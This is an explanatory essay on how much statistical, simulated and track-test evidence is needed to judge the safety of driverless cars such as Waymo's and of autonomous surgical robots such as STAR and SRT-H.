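A fleet with no fatal crashes may be very safe, or it may not have driven far enough to have one. The Poisson distribution helps to tell these apart. It gives the probability of each possible number of events when they happen independently and at a constant average rate. If a fleet has λ deaths per mile and drives n miles, it should have λn deaths on average, and the probability of having none is e^(−λn). The highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible is the one at which this probability falls to 5%:

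e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/n

If a fleet drives n miles without a death, the 95% upper limit on its death rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A fleet with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death.

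Surgery needs far fewer repetitions because serious injuries are more common. If surgeons injure the main bile duct in roughly 3 of every 1,000 gallbladder removals, a robot would need 1,000 operations without this injury to show that its rate is no higher, or about 1,600 if it caused one. After only eight successes, the number in one laboratory experiment on pig gallbladders, an injury rate as high as 31% is still plausible. The patients must also be a fair sample, because a thousand operations on healthy tissue would be weak evidence about inflamed tissue.

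### Miles needed before release

In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles of driving it would take to show that driverless cars are safe. At the time, Google's project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Kalra and Paddock considered a hypothetical fleet of 100 cars that would cover about 22 million miles a year by driving day and night at an average of 25 mph.

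| What the miles have to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (human rate 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, given no events | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
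| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

An estimate based on x deaths has a relative margin of error of about 1.96/√x, so estimating a death rate to within 20% takes enough miles for 96 deaths to occur. With the 11 billion miles, a fleet that really is 20% safer has a four-in-five chance of passing the test. With 5 billion miles, the chance is one in two. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

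Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as exactly known, although it had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013 and could fall further. They also used a normal approximation for the larger mileages, as did Mobileye and Volvo. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this approximation is inaccurate when crashes are few. The error matters most for very safe cars. If a fleet had 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, the formula behind the 11 billion figure would require only 177 million miles. That cannot be right, because even a record with no deaths needs 275 million. An exact Poisson calculation gives about 580 million.

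The report concluded that companies could not prove through test driving alone, before release, that their cars rarely kill people. That is still true, but cars now also accumulate miles while carrying paying passengers. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, and its total six months later implies that it was adding 3.5 to 3.9 million miles a week. At that rate, it drives as far in about six weeks as the imagined fleet would in a year. Even at 4 million miles a week, driving 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years.

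### Fatal crashes in Waymo's record

Waymo had reached 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026 and, at its recent pace, would have passed the RAND report's 275 million in early July. But 275 million miles are enough only if nobody has died, and at least two fatal crashes had involved Waymo's driverless cars.

One death occurred in San Francisco on 19 January 2025, when a speeding car hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, according to Humanoid Liability's *waymo 2025 incident tracker*. The other occurred in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025. According to Waymo's account to the regulator, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a Waymo car with no passengers was slowing to turn right and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcycle struck its rear corner. The rider fell into the road, and another car hit him and drove off.

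The total could be slightly higher. Waymo's published rates imply three crashes with a serious injury or a death, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco, so its comparison with human drivers includes at most three fatal crashes. The comparison leaves out any crash whose police report Waymo could not obtain. The period ended before a death in Dallas, where a car hit a man in August 2026 and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

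| Fatal crashes | 95% upper limit after 271.3 million miles, per 100 million miles | Miles needed to bring the limit down to 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 711 million |

Two fatal crashes give an observed rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles. This is below the human rate, but the data are also consistent with a true rate twice the human one.

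Both crashes belong in the comparison, although another vehicle reportedly ran into the Waymo each time, because the human figure includes every death, whoever was at fault. Many of those human drivers were also hit because of someone else's mistake, so excluding blameless crashes for Waymo would mean excluding them for human drivers too. Blame is also a poor guide to cause, because a car that stops where other drivers do not expect it to can raise the risk of a crash without breaking any rule.

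The comparison is also rough because the human figure counts deaths per mile on all US roads, while the Waymo figure counts fatal crashes involving one of its cars, mostly on city streets. When two human-driven cars collide fatally, national statistics record one crash but the miles of both cars, which probably makes Waymo look worse than it is. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles to test fatal crashes separately. The same miles are plenty for testing serious-injury and fatal crashes together. Waymo's cars were in three such crashes, and human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

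### Software that must almost never fail

Aerospace engineers had already reached a similar limit. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) complains that the RAND report mentions neither Butler and Finelli nor Littlewood and Strigini, who had dealt with the problem more than two decades earlier.

Aviation's usual target for catastrophic failures is one per billion hours. By the rule of three, a test to show that software meets this target would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or 1,000 copies running continuously for about 340 years. Butler and Finelli concluded that nobody can measure such a rate by testing. Running several separately written versions of a program and taking a majority vote does not solve the problem, because the calculated benefit depends on the versions failing independently, and proving that takes just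 as much testing.

Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who knows almost nothing about a program and watches it run for t hours without a failure. The observer should give it only about an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. Greater confidence has to come from other evidence, such as how engineers designed and checked the program.

Driving has a less demanding target than aviation. At 25 mph, the death rate for human driving amounts to one death in about 3.7 million hours, roughly 270 times the rate that aviation's target allows. A large fleet can therefore approach the required mileage.

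Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues later developed conservative Bayesian inference, a way to combine the test record with other evidence. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test. Nobody can justify such a detailed prior for a driverless car. The conservative method takes one or two beliefs from an assessor and uses the least favourable prior that fits them.

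Take an assessor who is 90% sure that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. The least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly a tenth (0.109 per 100 million miles) and the other 10% just above the human rate (1.09). If the fleet then drives n hundred million miles without a death, the odds that it is no worse than human drivers are

(0.9/0.1) × e^((1.09 − 0.109)n)

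A confidence of 95% requires odds of 19 to 1, which takes 76 million miles instead of 275 million. An assessor who starts only 50% sure needs 300 million miles.

A single death raises the requirement from 76 million to about 500 million miles, if the assessor assumes that no car could plausibly have a rate below 1% of the human rate. The assessor needs a floor like this because the least favourable prior would otherwise put the 90% probability at a rate of zero. A car with that rate could never have a fatal crash, so the death would rule out the favourable possibility altogether. The new requirement exceeds the 435 million miles needed without any prior evidence because the method always uses the least favourable prior.

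The initial 90% also needs support, which might come from design reviews, track tests or accelerated simulation. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses accelerated simulation to make dangerous encounters more frequent, and corrects the estimated crash rate for the change. An assessor who overrates the evidence for the 90% will require too few miles, and the mistake will not show up in the calculation.

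### Evidence after an update or in a new city

All these calculations treat the miles as if one unchanging driver had driven them. Koopman (2025) notes in the same mailing-list discussion that researchers have since explored many threats to the validity of conclusions from such calculations. Software updates are an obvious one. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, describes each release as a discontinuous change in the risk an insurer covers.

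Waymo's published comparison pools all its releases, because splitting them would leave too few crashes in each group. A release that has driven 4 million miles a week for four weeks has only 16 million miles of its own. Even if nobody has died in those miles, the upper limit on its death rate is 3 in 16 million miles, about 17 times the human rate. The next release will probably replace it long before that limit falls to the human rate.

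To use the old version's driving record as evidence for an updated version, a company would have to show that the update changes little beyond what was intended. It could run recorded drives through both versions and examine every point where their decisions differ. If they differ in one mile out of 1,000, the old record remains good evidence about the other 999, and engineers can concentrate on the differences. Road users in a recording can't react to a new decision, so the company also needs to simulate the stretches where the versions differ. Nobody can read a retrained network's behaviour from its weights, so the company has to rely on comparisons like these.

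A new city raises a similar problem, which Jang approaches as an insurer who has to set a price before any local crashes have occurred. Actuaries estimate a city's crash rate as

Z × (the city's own rate) + (1 − Z) × (the average rate of all cities), where Z = w/(w + K)

Here w is the amount of driving in the city. K is large when rates vary a lot by chance and small when cities truly differ. Jang applied a more elaborate version to 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas and got weights Z between 0.12 and 0.46. More than half of each city's estimate therefore came from outside the city, even though the data included crashes far less serious than fatal ones.

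Using evidence from one city to judge safety in another makes more sense when the cities are similar. Jang trained a neural network to measure similarity from road layout, land use, pedestrian exposure and human crash rates, but found that it would take about twelve cities to detect any advantage over simpler methods. Streets that are alike for human drivers may also differ for software, for example because road crews arrange cones differently.

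Some differences between past and new driving conditions are clear without statistics. Waymo notes that the cities in its comparison get no appreciable snow, so its record there is not evidence of how its cars drive in snow. It has since opened in Denver, where it snows. If Waymo keeps its cars parked when it snows, the old record is still relevant to the rest of the year. To drive in snow, it needs new evidence, starting with supervised miles.

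### Expected harms before a halt

The blast radius of a faulty update depends on how long the update stays in service. A simple formula gives the expected number of harms before a halt:

H = r × M × T

Here r is the number of extra harms the fault causes per million miles, M is how many million miles the fleet drives each week, and T is the number of weeks the company takes to detect and stop the fault.

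Waymo has about 0.01 serious-injury crashes per million miles, or one every 25 weeks at 4 million miles a week. If a faulty update raised the rate to 0.05, there would be one every five weeks on average, or three in about 15 weeks. The fault would account for 2.4 of the three (0.04 × 4 × 15), and the rest would have happened anyway.

One or two serious crashes in 15 weeks would be weak evidence that something has changed, because at the old rate there is a 45% chance of at least one and a 12% chance of at least two. A third crash would be fairly clear evidence, since the chance of three or more at the old rate is only 2%. But waiting for a third crash could leave the fault unnoticed, because at the higher rate there is a 42% chance of fewer than three crashes by week 15. A comparison with human drivers would not reveal the fault either, since the higher rate of 0.05 is still only about a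 quarter of theirs.

If the fleet drove five times as far each week, it would reach three crashes in three weeks instead of 15. Detecting the fault would still take three crashes, but more crashes would happen before it was fixed. Waymo took six weeks to finish updating its driverless cars after the construction-zone incidents of 18 May 2026. In six weeks, a fault that adds 0.04 serious crashes per million miles causes about one at 4 million miles a week and about five at 20 million. A large fleet therefore needs a way to prevent these crashes before the repair is ready, such as keeping cars off the affected roads.

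Regulators and researchers cannot always do this calculation. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opens an investigation into a Waymo car that struck a child near a school, estimates that 3,067 vehicles used the same generation of driving system. But *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a safety research institute funded by US insurers, points out that companies must report crashes but not miles driven. Without the mileage, an outsider cannot tell whether more crashes mean a worse system or just more driving.

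### Staged release and leading indicators

A company can reduce M by giving an update to a few cars first. Suppose an update causes one serious crash per 100,000 miles. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would have about 40 of these crashes in the first week. If only 1% of the fleet has the update, the first crash takes about two and a half weeks on average. But a staged release does not help with the smaller fault in the earlier example. At 0.05 serious crashes per million miles, 1% of the fleet would take almost ten years on average to have one.

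Leading indicators such as near misses can reduce T. If a certain kind of near miss, such as braking at the last moment for a pedestrian, happens 100 times for every serious crash, the whole fleet in the same example would normally have four a week, and the faulty update would raise this to 20. The company would notice within a week, when the expected number of serious crashes was only 0.2. If a tenth of the fleet had the update, those vehicles would have about four near misses in two weeks instead of the usual 0.8. If only 1% had it, they would have one every five weeks, so the first stage of the rollout has to include enough vehicles for near misses to reveal a fault.

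This assumes that near misses and serious harm rise together. Waymo's data can partly test this, with minor injuries in place of near misses. Among human drivers in the five cities it covers, Phoenix has the lowest rate of injury crashes, followed by Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and San Francisco. The order is the same for serious-injury crashes, which would happen by chance only once in 120 times. Minor and serious injuries therefore seem to rise together, at least from city to city.

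Predicting serious crashes from injury crashes works less well. Human drivers have about 57 serious crashes for every 1,000 injury crashes. At that ratio, about ten of the roughly 180 injury crashes involving Waymo's cars should have been serious, but three were. The ratio seems to depend on the driver, and a software update could change it too. Three serious crashes are still too few to test whether a software version with more minor crashes goes on to have more serious ones.

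An indicator of serious harm is more convincing when it shares a cause with that harm. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, so the overall injury count could fall even if the cars got worse at detecting children. Passing a stopped school bus is more closely related to the risk of hitting a child, because it puts a moving car where a child may be crossing. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining repeated cases in Austin. On 12 January 2026, for example, a Waymo passed a school bus with its stop arms out, and no crash occurred.

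Nobody knows how many such passes it takes to injure a child, so the count cannot give an injury rate. It can still justify an investigation or a pause in service before anyone gets hurt. The company must not make a lower count the goal, since engineers could tune the software to reduce recorded near misses without making the car safer. An indicator like this also needs its own benchmark rate, because other vehicles make the same passes. Six vehicles passed the bus on 12 January, including the passenger car directly behind the Waymo.

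## Simulation and track tests of driverless vehicles

Before releasing a driverless car, a company needs to know whether it will stop for a child who runs out from behind a van. This is too rare to wait for on the road and too dangerous to stage with a real child. Engineers therefore recreate it in simulation, where the driving software controls a virtual car, or on a closed track, where a real car drives toward a child-sized dummy.

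Waymo combines track tests with simulation. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how staff act out a conflict on a track at a safe distance while the car records what its sensors detect. They rehearse with only one participant moving at a time, and mark a line that the others must not cross. Engineers can then change the recording so that the other road user is closer or faster and the car has to brake or swerve hard. Waymo runs each new software version through the altered scene in simulation. If a scene is too dangerous even to rehearse, or needs something the track lacks, such as a tram, engineers generate all the sensor data by computer.

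### Scenario-based testing

Engineers call this approach scenario-based testing, and it starts from the operational design domain (ODD). When Waymo prepared to launch in San Francisco and central Phoenix, it already had a set of scenarios for the suburb of Chandler, Arizona. Some no longer applied because the new area had lower speed limits and no roundabouts. But the new area had eight to nine times as many pedestrians as Chandler, and crowds of more than 20 were 50 times as likely in San Francisco. Engineers added scenarios in which a pedestrian breaks away from a crowd or jumps out of the back of a double-parked delivery truck.

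Waymo's engineers collect scenarios by listing combinations of road users, road layouts and manoeuvres, and dropping those that cannot lead to a conflict. They compare the list with police crash records, recordings of human near misses and their own test drives.

Testers then vary the details of each scenario, which produces too many cases to test. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed, the distance, the light and the pedestrian's clothing all matter. Ten values for each give 100,000 cases, and a sixth detail would make it a million. Waymo tests representative values instead of every combination. Liu and colleagues, at the University of Michigan, chose cases by difficulty. For vehicles that cut in, they took 11,701 examples from recorded traffic and calculated how hard a car must brake to avoid a collision in each. They skipped cases that needed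 almost no braking, or more than any human in the data managed, and tested the hardest of the remaining cases most densely.

Waymo sets a pass mark for its tests by comparing its software with a computer model of a sober driver who never looks away from the road, a standard no real driver meets. The model simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, and uses the best outcome. Waymo's software must do at least as well as the model, both in the number of collisions and in the number likely to cause serious injury. This applies within each of 35 groups of scenarios, so that good results with cyclists, for example, cannot offset poor results with turning cars.

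The software met this standard for San Francisco and Phoenix in more than 13,000 scenarios. Waymo chose the scenarios, built the simulator and set the pass mark itself, so the result depends on the company's judgement. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new version had more simulated collisions than the previous one because it braked early instead of passing close by. Waymo considered this behaviour more cautious and made no further changes.

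### Why a list cannot measure its own gaps

Nobody knows how many kinds of dangerous situation exist, so nobody can say what percentage of them the list of 13,000 scenarios covers. Only new data can reveal gaps. Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 events in which a test driver had taken over and a simulation showed that the car would otherwise have collided. The list lacked 106 of them, or 25%. In 46 of these, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in an unexpected way.

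Waymo added the missing scenes, which brought coverage of those 419 events to 100%, but the next 419 could still contain scenes that are not on the list. Kusano and colleagues argue that the list converges on a representative set as this process continues. If so, the share of events missing from the list should fall from one review to the next.

Statisticians can use the Good–Turing formula to estimate the probability that the next event will be of a new kind. They divide the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of events. If 1,000 recorded conflicts include 40 kinds that occurred only once, the next conflict has about a one in 25 chance of being of a new kind. The estimate depends on how finely engineers divide conflicts into kinds. It also doesn't measure danger, and a rare kind may be far more dangerous than a common one.

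### Importance sampling

Even a perfect score on such a list does not give a crash rate, because the list does not record how often each situation occurs. A simulator that reproduces ordinary traffic could provide one, but its virtual cars would crash as rarely as real ones. Importance sampling gets around this by making dangerous events more frequent and then giving each crash less weight:

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ A(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

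n is the number of tests, and xᵢ is everything the surrounding traffic does in test i. A is 1 if the car crashes and 0 otherwise. P is the probability of that traffic behavior in natural conditions, and q is its probability in the test.

Suppose a car crashes only when another vehicle cuts in sharply. This happens on one trip in 10,000, and the car then crashes one time in 100, so its true rate is one crash per million trips. If the tester makes the cut-in happen on half of all simulated trips, each crash must be weighted by 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 to correct for the change. About 50 crashes will occur in 10,000 simulated trips, which gives an estimated rate of 50 × 0.0002/10,000, or one crash per million trips. In natural traffic, it would take about 50 million trips to see 50 crashes.

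The estimate is right on average only if the test can produce every event that might cause a crash in natural traffic. Suppose a mattress also falls off a lorry on one trip in 100,000, and the car crashes on a fifth of those trips. The true rate is then three crashes per million trips, but a test without mattresses would still give one per million, and more trips would only make the wrong answer look more precise. If the tester includes mattresses at their natural frequency, the estimate is right on average, but 98% of tests with 10,000 trips would contain no mattress crash.

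### Training the surrounding traffic

Choosing by hand which events to make more frequent is hard when many vehicles can each brake, accelerate or change lanes ten times a second. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to make this choice.

Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error, using rewards. Most moments of simulated driving involve no danger, which makes it hard for the network to learn from the few informative ones. Dense reinforcement learning trains only on those informative moments and discards the rest. In one experiment, the network controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the car under test and earned a reward whenever that car crashed. Discarding 99.3% of the time steps let it learn to cause crashes, while ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress.

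A network that simply causes crashes is useful for finding faults, but it may rely on manoeuvres that real drivers almost never make. To estimate a crash rate, the researchers used a different reward, which penalised crashes with large weights because a few such crashes can distort the estimate. The network then set only the probability that the most threatening vehicle would make a hostile move, while all the other vehicles drove naturally.

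On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed about once in 310 tests, compared with once in 6.3 million tests in natural traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the experiment's precision. Estimating the rate to within 30% took about 91,000 tests instead of 190 million, roughly 2,100 times fewer.

The researchers also drove a real Lincoln among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. The Lincoln ran Autoware, an open-source automated driving system (ADS). Reaching the same precision took 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban one, compared with about 25 million and 21 million in natural traffic. This saving is calculated, because nobody could drive that many real laps. The "natural" traffic was simulated from recordings of human drivers, and the simulation mainly varied the vehicles and road layouts, not the weather.

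### The Michigan assessment

The Michigan group has since turned the method into a test that an outside body could run without knowing how the software works. Liu and colleagues published a first version in 2025 and an expanded one in October 2026. One part of the test checks 14 driving skills, and the other estimates a crash rate by importance sampling. They applied the test to Autoware.Universe, a newer version of Autoware.

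It passed six of the 14 skills in both versions of the study, but not the same six:

| Skill | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to a vehicle that cuts in | Failed 14 of 46 cases | Passed all 36 cases |
| Responding to a vehicle drifting over from the next lane | Failed 7 of 46 cases | Passed all 36 cases |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | Passed all 53 cases | Collided in 7 of 273 runs |
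| Merging into a roundabout | Passed all 40 cases | Collided in 8 of 120 runs |

The software runs each case three times and fails the skill if it collides in any run. A system that collides occasionally can therefore pass or fail by chance, or depending on which cases the testers choose. Other failures were clear in both the 2025 and 2026 tests. In 2026 the software hit 79% of pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk. In one 2025 case the pedestrian started 14.7 m away, which the researchers classed as low risk, but the car braked late and never harder than 2.5 m/s².

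In the method of Liu and colleagues, a pass also depends on the assumption that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. In their cut-in example, they set the probability of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. This assumption needs its own evidence, because a neural network can fail after a small change in its input.

Liu and colleagues estimated Autoware.Universe's crash rate by having it drive about 3,500 laps of a virtual copy of Mcity, the university's test track. The estimate was about one crash every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. They note that Autoware may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's, so the figure is a poor estimate of the crash rate of cars now in service.

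To check the simulator, the researchers filled it with virtual human drivers, who had 2.93 crashes per million miles compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had adjusted how often the virtual drivers overlooked a nearby vehicle until the simulated crash types matched the records. A stricter test would be to predict crashes on roads whose records were not used in the tuning. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* uses more detailed data from roadside sensors at a busy roundabout in Ann Arbor, including the paths of vehicles in real crashes.

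The track tests were much smaller. A Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5, which requires human supervision, faced a dummy car turning across its path and a dummy child crossing the road, both on platforms low enough for a car to drive over. The Tesla passed all ten cases, but with so few tests, a failure rate as high as 26% is still plausible.

The team also drove a Lincoln running Autoware.Universe around Mcity among virtual vehicles, and it had various virtual crashes, as in the simulation. In one, a virtual car ran a red light, and the Lincoln slowed down but still hit it. These laps tested real brakes and steering but not perception, because the researchers gave the software the exact position of every vehicle in both the simulation and the laps.

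### Replaying fatal crashes

In 2021, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler and, in simulation, replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software (*Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*).

Scanlon and colleagues, who worked for Waymo, selected crashes by general criteria rather than one by one. They started with every fatal crash in the city from 2008 to 2017 and kept those for which they had a map and enough data, and in which a passenger vehicle was among the first to collide. According to Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021), the company left out crashes its cars would not face, such as those outside their operating area. These criteria left 72 crashes.

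In 52 simulations, the software replaced the driver whose unexpected action had started the crash and avoided every collision. In another 39, it replaced the driver who had to react. It avoided the collision in 82% of these and made it less severe in 10%. In the remaining 8%, another vehicle hit the software-driven car from behind, as in the original crash.

The perfect score is less surprising than it seems, because many fatal crashes start with human mistakes, such as speeding or drunk driving, that the software does not repeat. However, the software may make mistakes of its own. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that human crashes may not represent those of a widely used ADS. They also ran each case only once, without varying the details that police reports leave uncertain.

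Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, reported a similar result. It examined 32 fatal truck collisions between Dallas and Houston and considered 29 relevant to its business, according to Axios' *How Dallas became the proving ground for autonomous trucks* (2023). Aurora's *Preventing fatal collisions* says its system could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash in each of these 29 cases, and concludes that the system would have prevented all of them. This result should therefore be compared with Waymo's 52 out of 52, not with results on the harder task of reacting to someone else's mistake. Results like these would be more convincing if an outside body chose and reconstructed the crashes.

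Replays also become less useful once engineers have used them to improve the software. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Waymo simulated what would have happened if test drivers had not taken over, using the software version that was in the car at the time. It considered a newer version potentially misleading because engineers had already learned from those events.

### Perception errors and learned simulators

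Researchers can test the effect of faulty perception by deliberately introducing errors, a technique called fault injection. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) corrupted the information passing from a virtual car's perception system to its planning software. The car had to cross a junction without traffic lights while other vehicles drove across its path. The team ran 9,661 simulations with errors and 8,695 without.

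Missed vehicles, blind areas, phantom objects, delays and angular drift all significantly increased the odds of a collision. Linear drift made the car pass closer to other vehicles but did not significantly increase collisions. The method compares simulated drives and does not require realistic error rates, so it can show which errors are dangerous at this junction but not how often they would make a real car crash. Engineers would need to know how often a real perception system makes each error, and how long the error lasts, to estimate that crash rate.

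Another approach is to simulate what the sensors detect. A learned world model is a neural network that uses recorded data to generate what could happen next, sometimes including the camera images. Liu and colleagues suggest Nvidia's Cosmos for testing end-to-end driving systems, which need sensor data as input. They also think world models are promising for imitating human drivers over long periods, but say more research is needed to close the gap between the models and reality. One way to measure that gap would be to drive the same route on the road and in the model, then compare what the car detects and how it responds.

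A world model can also share the weaknesses of the driving software it tests. If both were trained on the same recordings, and an object is missing from those recordings, the software may fail to recognise the object and the world model may never generate it. The software could then pass every simulated test despite this weakness, which is a kind of common-cause failure.

### How well a simulator matches the road

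Waymo checks its simulator against track tests before it starts driverless service in a new area. Kusano and colleagues describe staging about 70 scenarios with soft dummies and running the same software in simulation. The simulator must produce at least as many collisions as the track tests, and in most cases the simulated car must be level with the real one or ahead of it. Any error should therefore make the software look worse than it is. But the check is limited to things a car can safely hit, such as pedestrian and cyclist dummies, so it does not directly test high-speed collisions between vehicles. Because the check compares total collisions, a false collision in one simulated scenario could also offset a missed one in another.

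A more basic objection is that a simulator leaves out whatever its makers did not foresee. Developers reply that they calibrate it with data from real driving and add anything missing that they find in the data.

Simulators find unforeseen problems when these arise from familiar elements. In the Michigan tests, another virtual vehicle edged into a small roundabout at one position relative to the car, and Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck. Liu and colleagues reported the fault, and the developers fixed it. In the same tests, a car stopped in the middle of a junction because its predictions did not account for the red light facing another vehicle.

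The reply is weaker when the simulation omits something entirely. Calibration can correct how often virtual drivers cut in, but it cannot add an object that nobody has modelled, such as a mattress. Importance sampling does not help either, because P describes the simulated traffic, so an estimate can be unbiased for the simulator but wrong for real roads. Records of human crashes are also a poor source of mistakes that only software makes. Waymo's collision-avoidance scenarios cover conflicts that another road user starts, but in May 2026 its own cars made the mistake of driving into closed freeway lanes.

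That incident gave Waymo field data on this problem, but similar incidents followed even after the company updated the software. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) had already argued that neither simulation alone nor driving alone is enough for a confident release decision. A failure in simulation is stronger evidence than a pass, because engineers can often reproduce a failure on a track, while a pass covers only the situations the simulator can create.

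## Experiments with surgical robots that act on their own

Surgery is even harder to simulate than driving, because tissue moves and changes shape while a robot works on it. *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy*, a review of autonomous surgery, compares anatomy to the road, the instrument to the car and surgical technique to driving style. It attributes most of the difficulty to the anatomy. Breathing shifts the organs, the bowel contracts, different organs can have similar textures, and anatomy varies from patient to patient. Pulling tissue aside to look behind it also moves whatever is attached to it.

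A robot also cannot undo a cut, and even a clip can cause damage if it is placed on the wrong duct. Stopping partway does not make the patient safe, because someone still has to finish the operation.

Researchers usually test these robots on models or removed organs first, then on living animals, and only then on people. Learned systems that clip and cut around internal organs have so far been tested on living animals but not on people.

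### Stitching intestine

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) sewed pig intestine in 2016 and again in 2022, the second time through keyhole incisions. Surgeons join two ends of bowel with a ring of stitches, and one badly placed stitch can cause a leak. ASME's *Robot Performs Laparoscopic Surgery* gives a leak rate of 10% or more for keyhole joins in people.

The robot STAR planned its stitches, a person approved the plan, and STAR then sewed by itself, according to *Autonomous Robotic Surgery*. It navigated using a camera that detected fluorescent markers on the tissue. Engineers had written its sequence of actions by hand.

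The keyhole experiment involved four living pigs. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that STAR's stitches varied less in spacing and depth than those of expert surgeons. But in tests on living animals, STAR placed only 66% of stitches correctly at the first attempt and made an average of 0.34 corrections per stitch, according to *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer*. That would be about seven corrections in a join of 20 stitches. The robot can pull the needle back and try again, though each attempt may leave another hole in the bowel.

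Neater stitches should reduce leaks, but a test on four pigs is too small to show whether they do. Even if 10% of the robot's joins leaked, there would be a 66% chance that none of the four did.

### Clipping and cutting with SRT-H

By 2025, some of the same researchers at Johns Hopkins University had moved from hand-written rules to machine learning. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a da Vinci, a robot that surgeons in thousands of hospitals steer by hand, to do part of a gallbladder removal on its own.

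The surgical robot SRT-H did only the clipping and cutting in a gallbladder removal, as Axel Krieger, who worked on the robot, explained in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025). A surgeon first frees the gallbladder from the liver, then clips and cuts the artery and the duct attached to it, and finally takes it out. SRT-H put three clips on each tube and cut between them. The experiment left out the dissection, when a surgeon operating on inflamed tissue has to work out which duct is which.

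SRT-H consists of two policies, which are neural networks that turn camera images into decisions or movements. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the high-level policy processes the five latest images from the camera inside the body every three seconds. It outputs the next step in words, such as placing the second clip on the left tube. It also outputs a flag for whether something needs correcting and a corrective instruction, such as moving the right arm to the right.

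The low-level policy receives the corrective instruction if the flag is on and the next step otherwise. It uses this instruction, along with images from the same camera and two more on the robot's wrists, to generate about two seconds of movement.

To train both policies, the team recorded about 17 hours of people operating the robot on 34 pig gallbladders, and annotators labelled roughly 16,000 short sequences. Some recordings deliberately began with a mistake, such as a missed grasp, so that the robot could learn to recover. STAR, by contrast, is a hand-built system. *AGRO-SUVIDE* (2026), a paper on a robot that removes damaged tissue, notes that hand-built systems are fast, predictable and fully inspectable but depend heavily on the engineer who tunes them. A learned policy needs less of this tuning and no markers on the tissue, but it is much harder to inspect.

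The team then tested SRT-H on eight gallbladders not used in its training. The robot completed all 17 steps on each one, and nobody steered or corrected it. It paused while people reloaded the clips and swapped the tools, which a surgical nurse normally does.

### Counting the corrections

SRT-H succeeded on all eight gallbladders, but it corrected itself about six times on each, according to ZME Science, or about 48 times in all. The team's project page, *SRT-H* (2025), includes videos of three such corrections. In one, the grasper misses the gallbladder, and in another, the clip applier overshoots its target. In the third, the clip applier goes for both tubes at once, and the high-level policy redirects it to one.

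A missed grasp loses a few seconds, but a clip positioned around the wrong structure would cause an injury if closed. Sorting the 48 corrections by type would therefore give a better leading indicator of injury risk than the success rate.

Corrections help only before a mistake becomes irreversible, and the team writes that it designed the system to recover from small, non-critical mistakes. In the team's measurements, the high-level policy chose the right next step 97% of the time and set the correction flag correctly 95% of the time. It chose the right correction, out of 18 possible movements, 70% of the time. With an output every three seconds, 95% accuracy means about one wrong flag a minute. Most of these probably do no harm, because another output follows three seconds later. But scissors can close in less than three seconds, so a wrong output just before a cut can cause harm before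 the next one replaces it.

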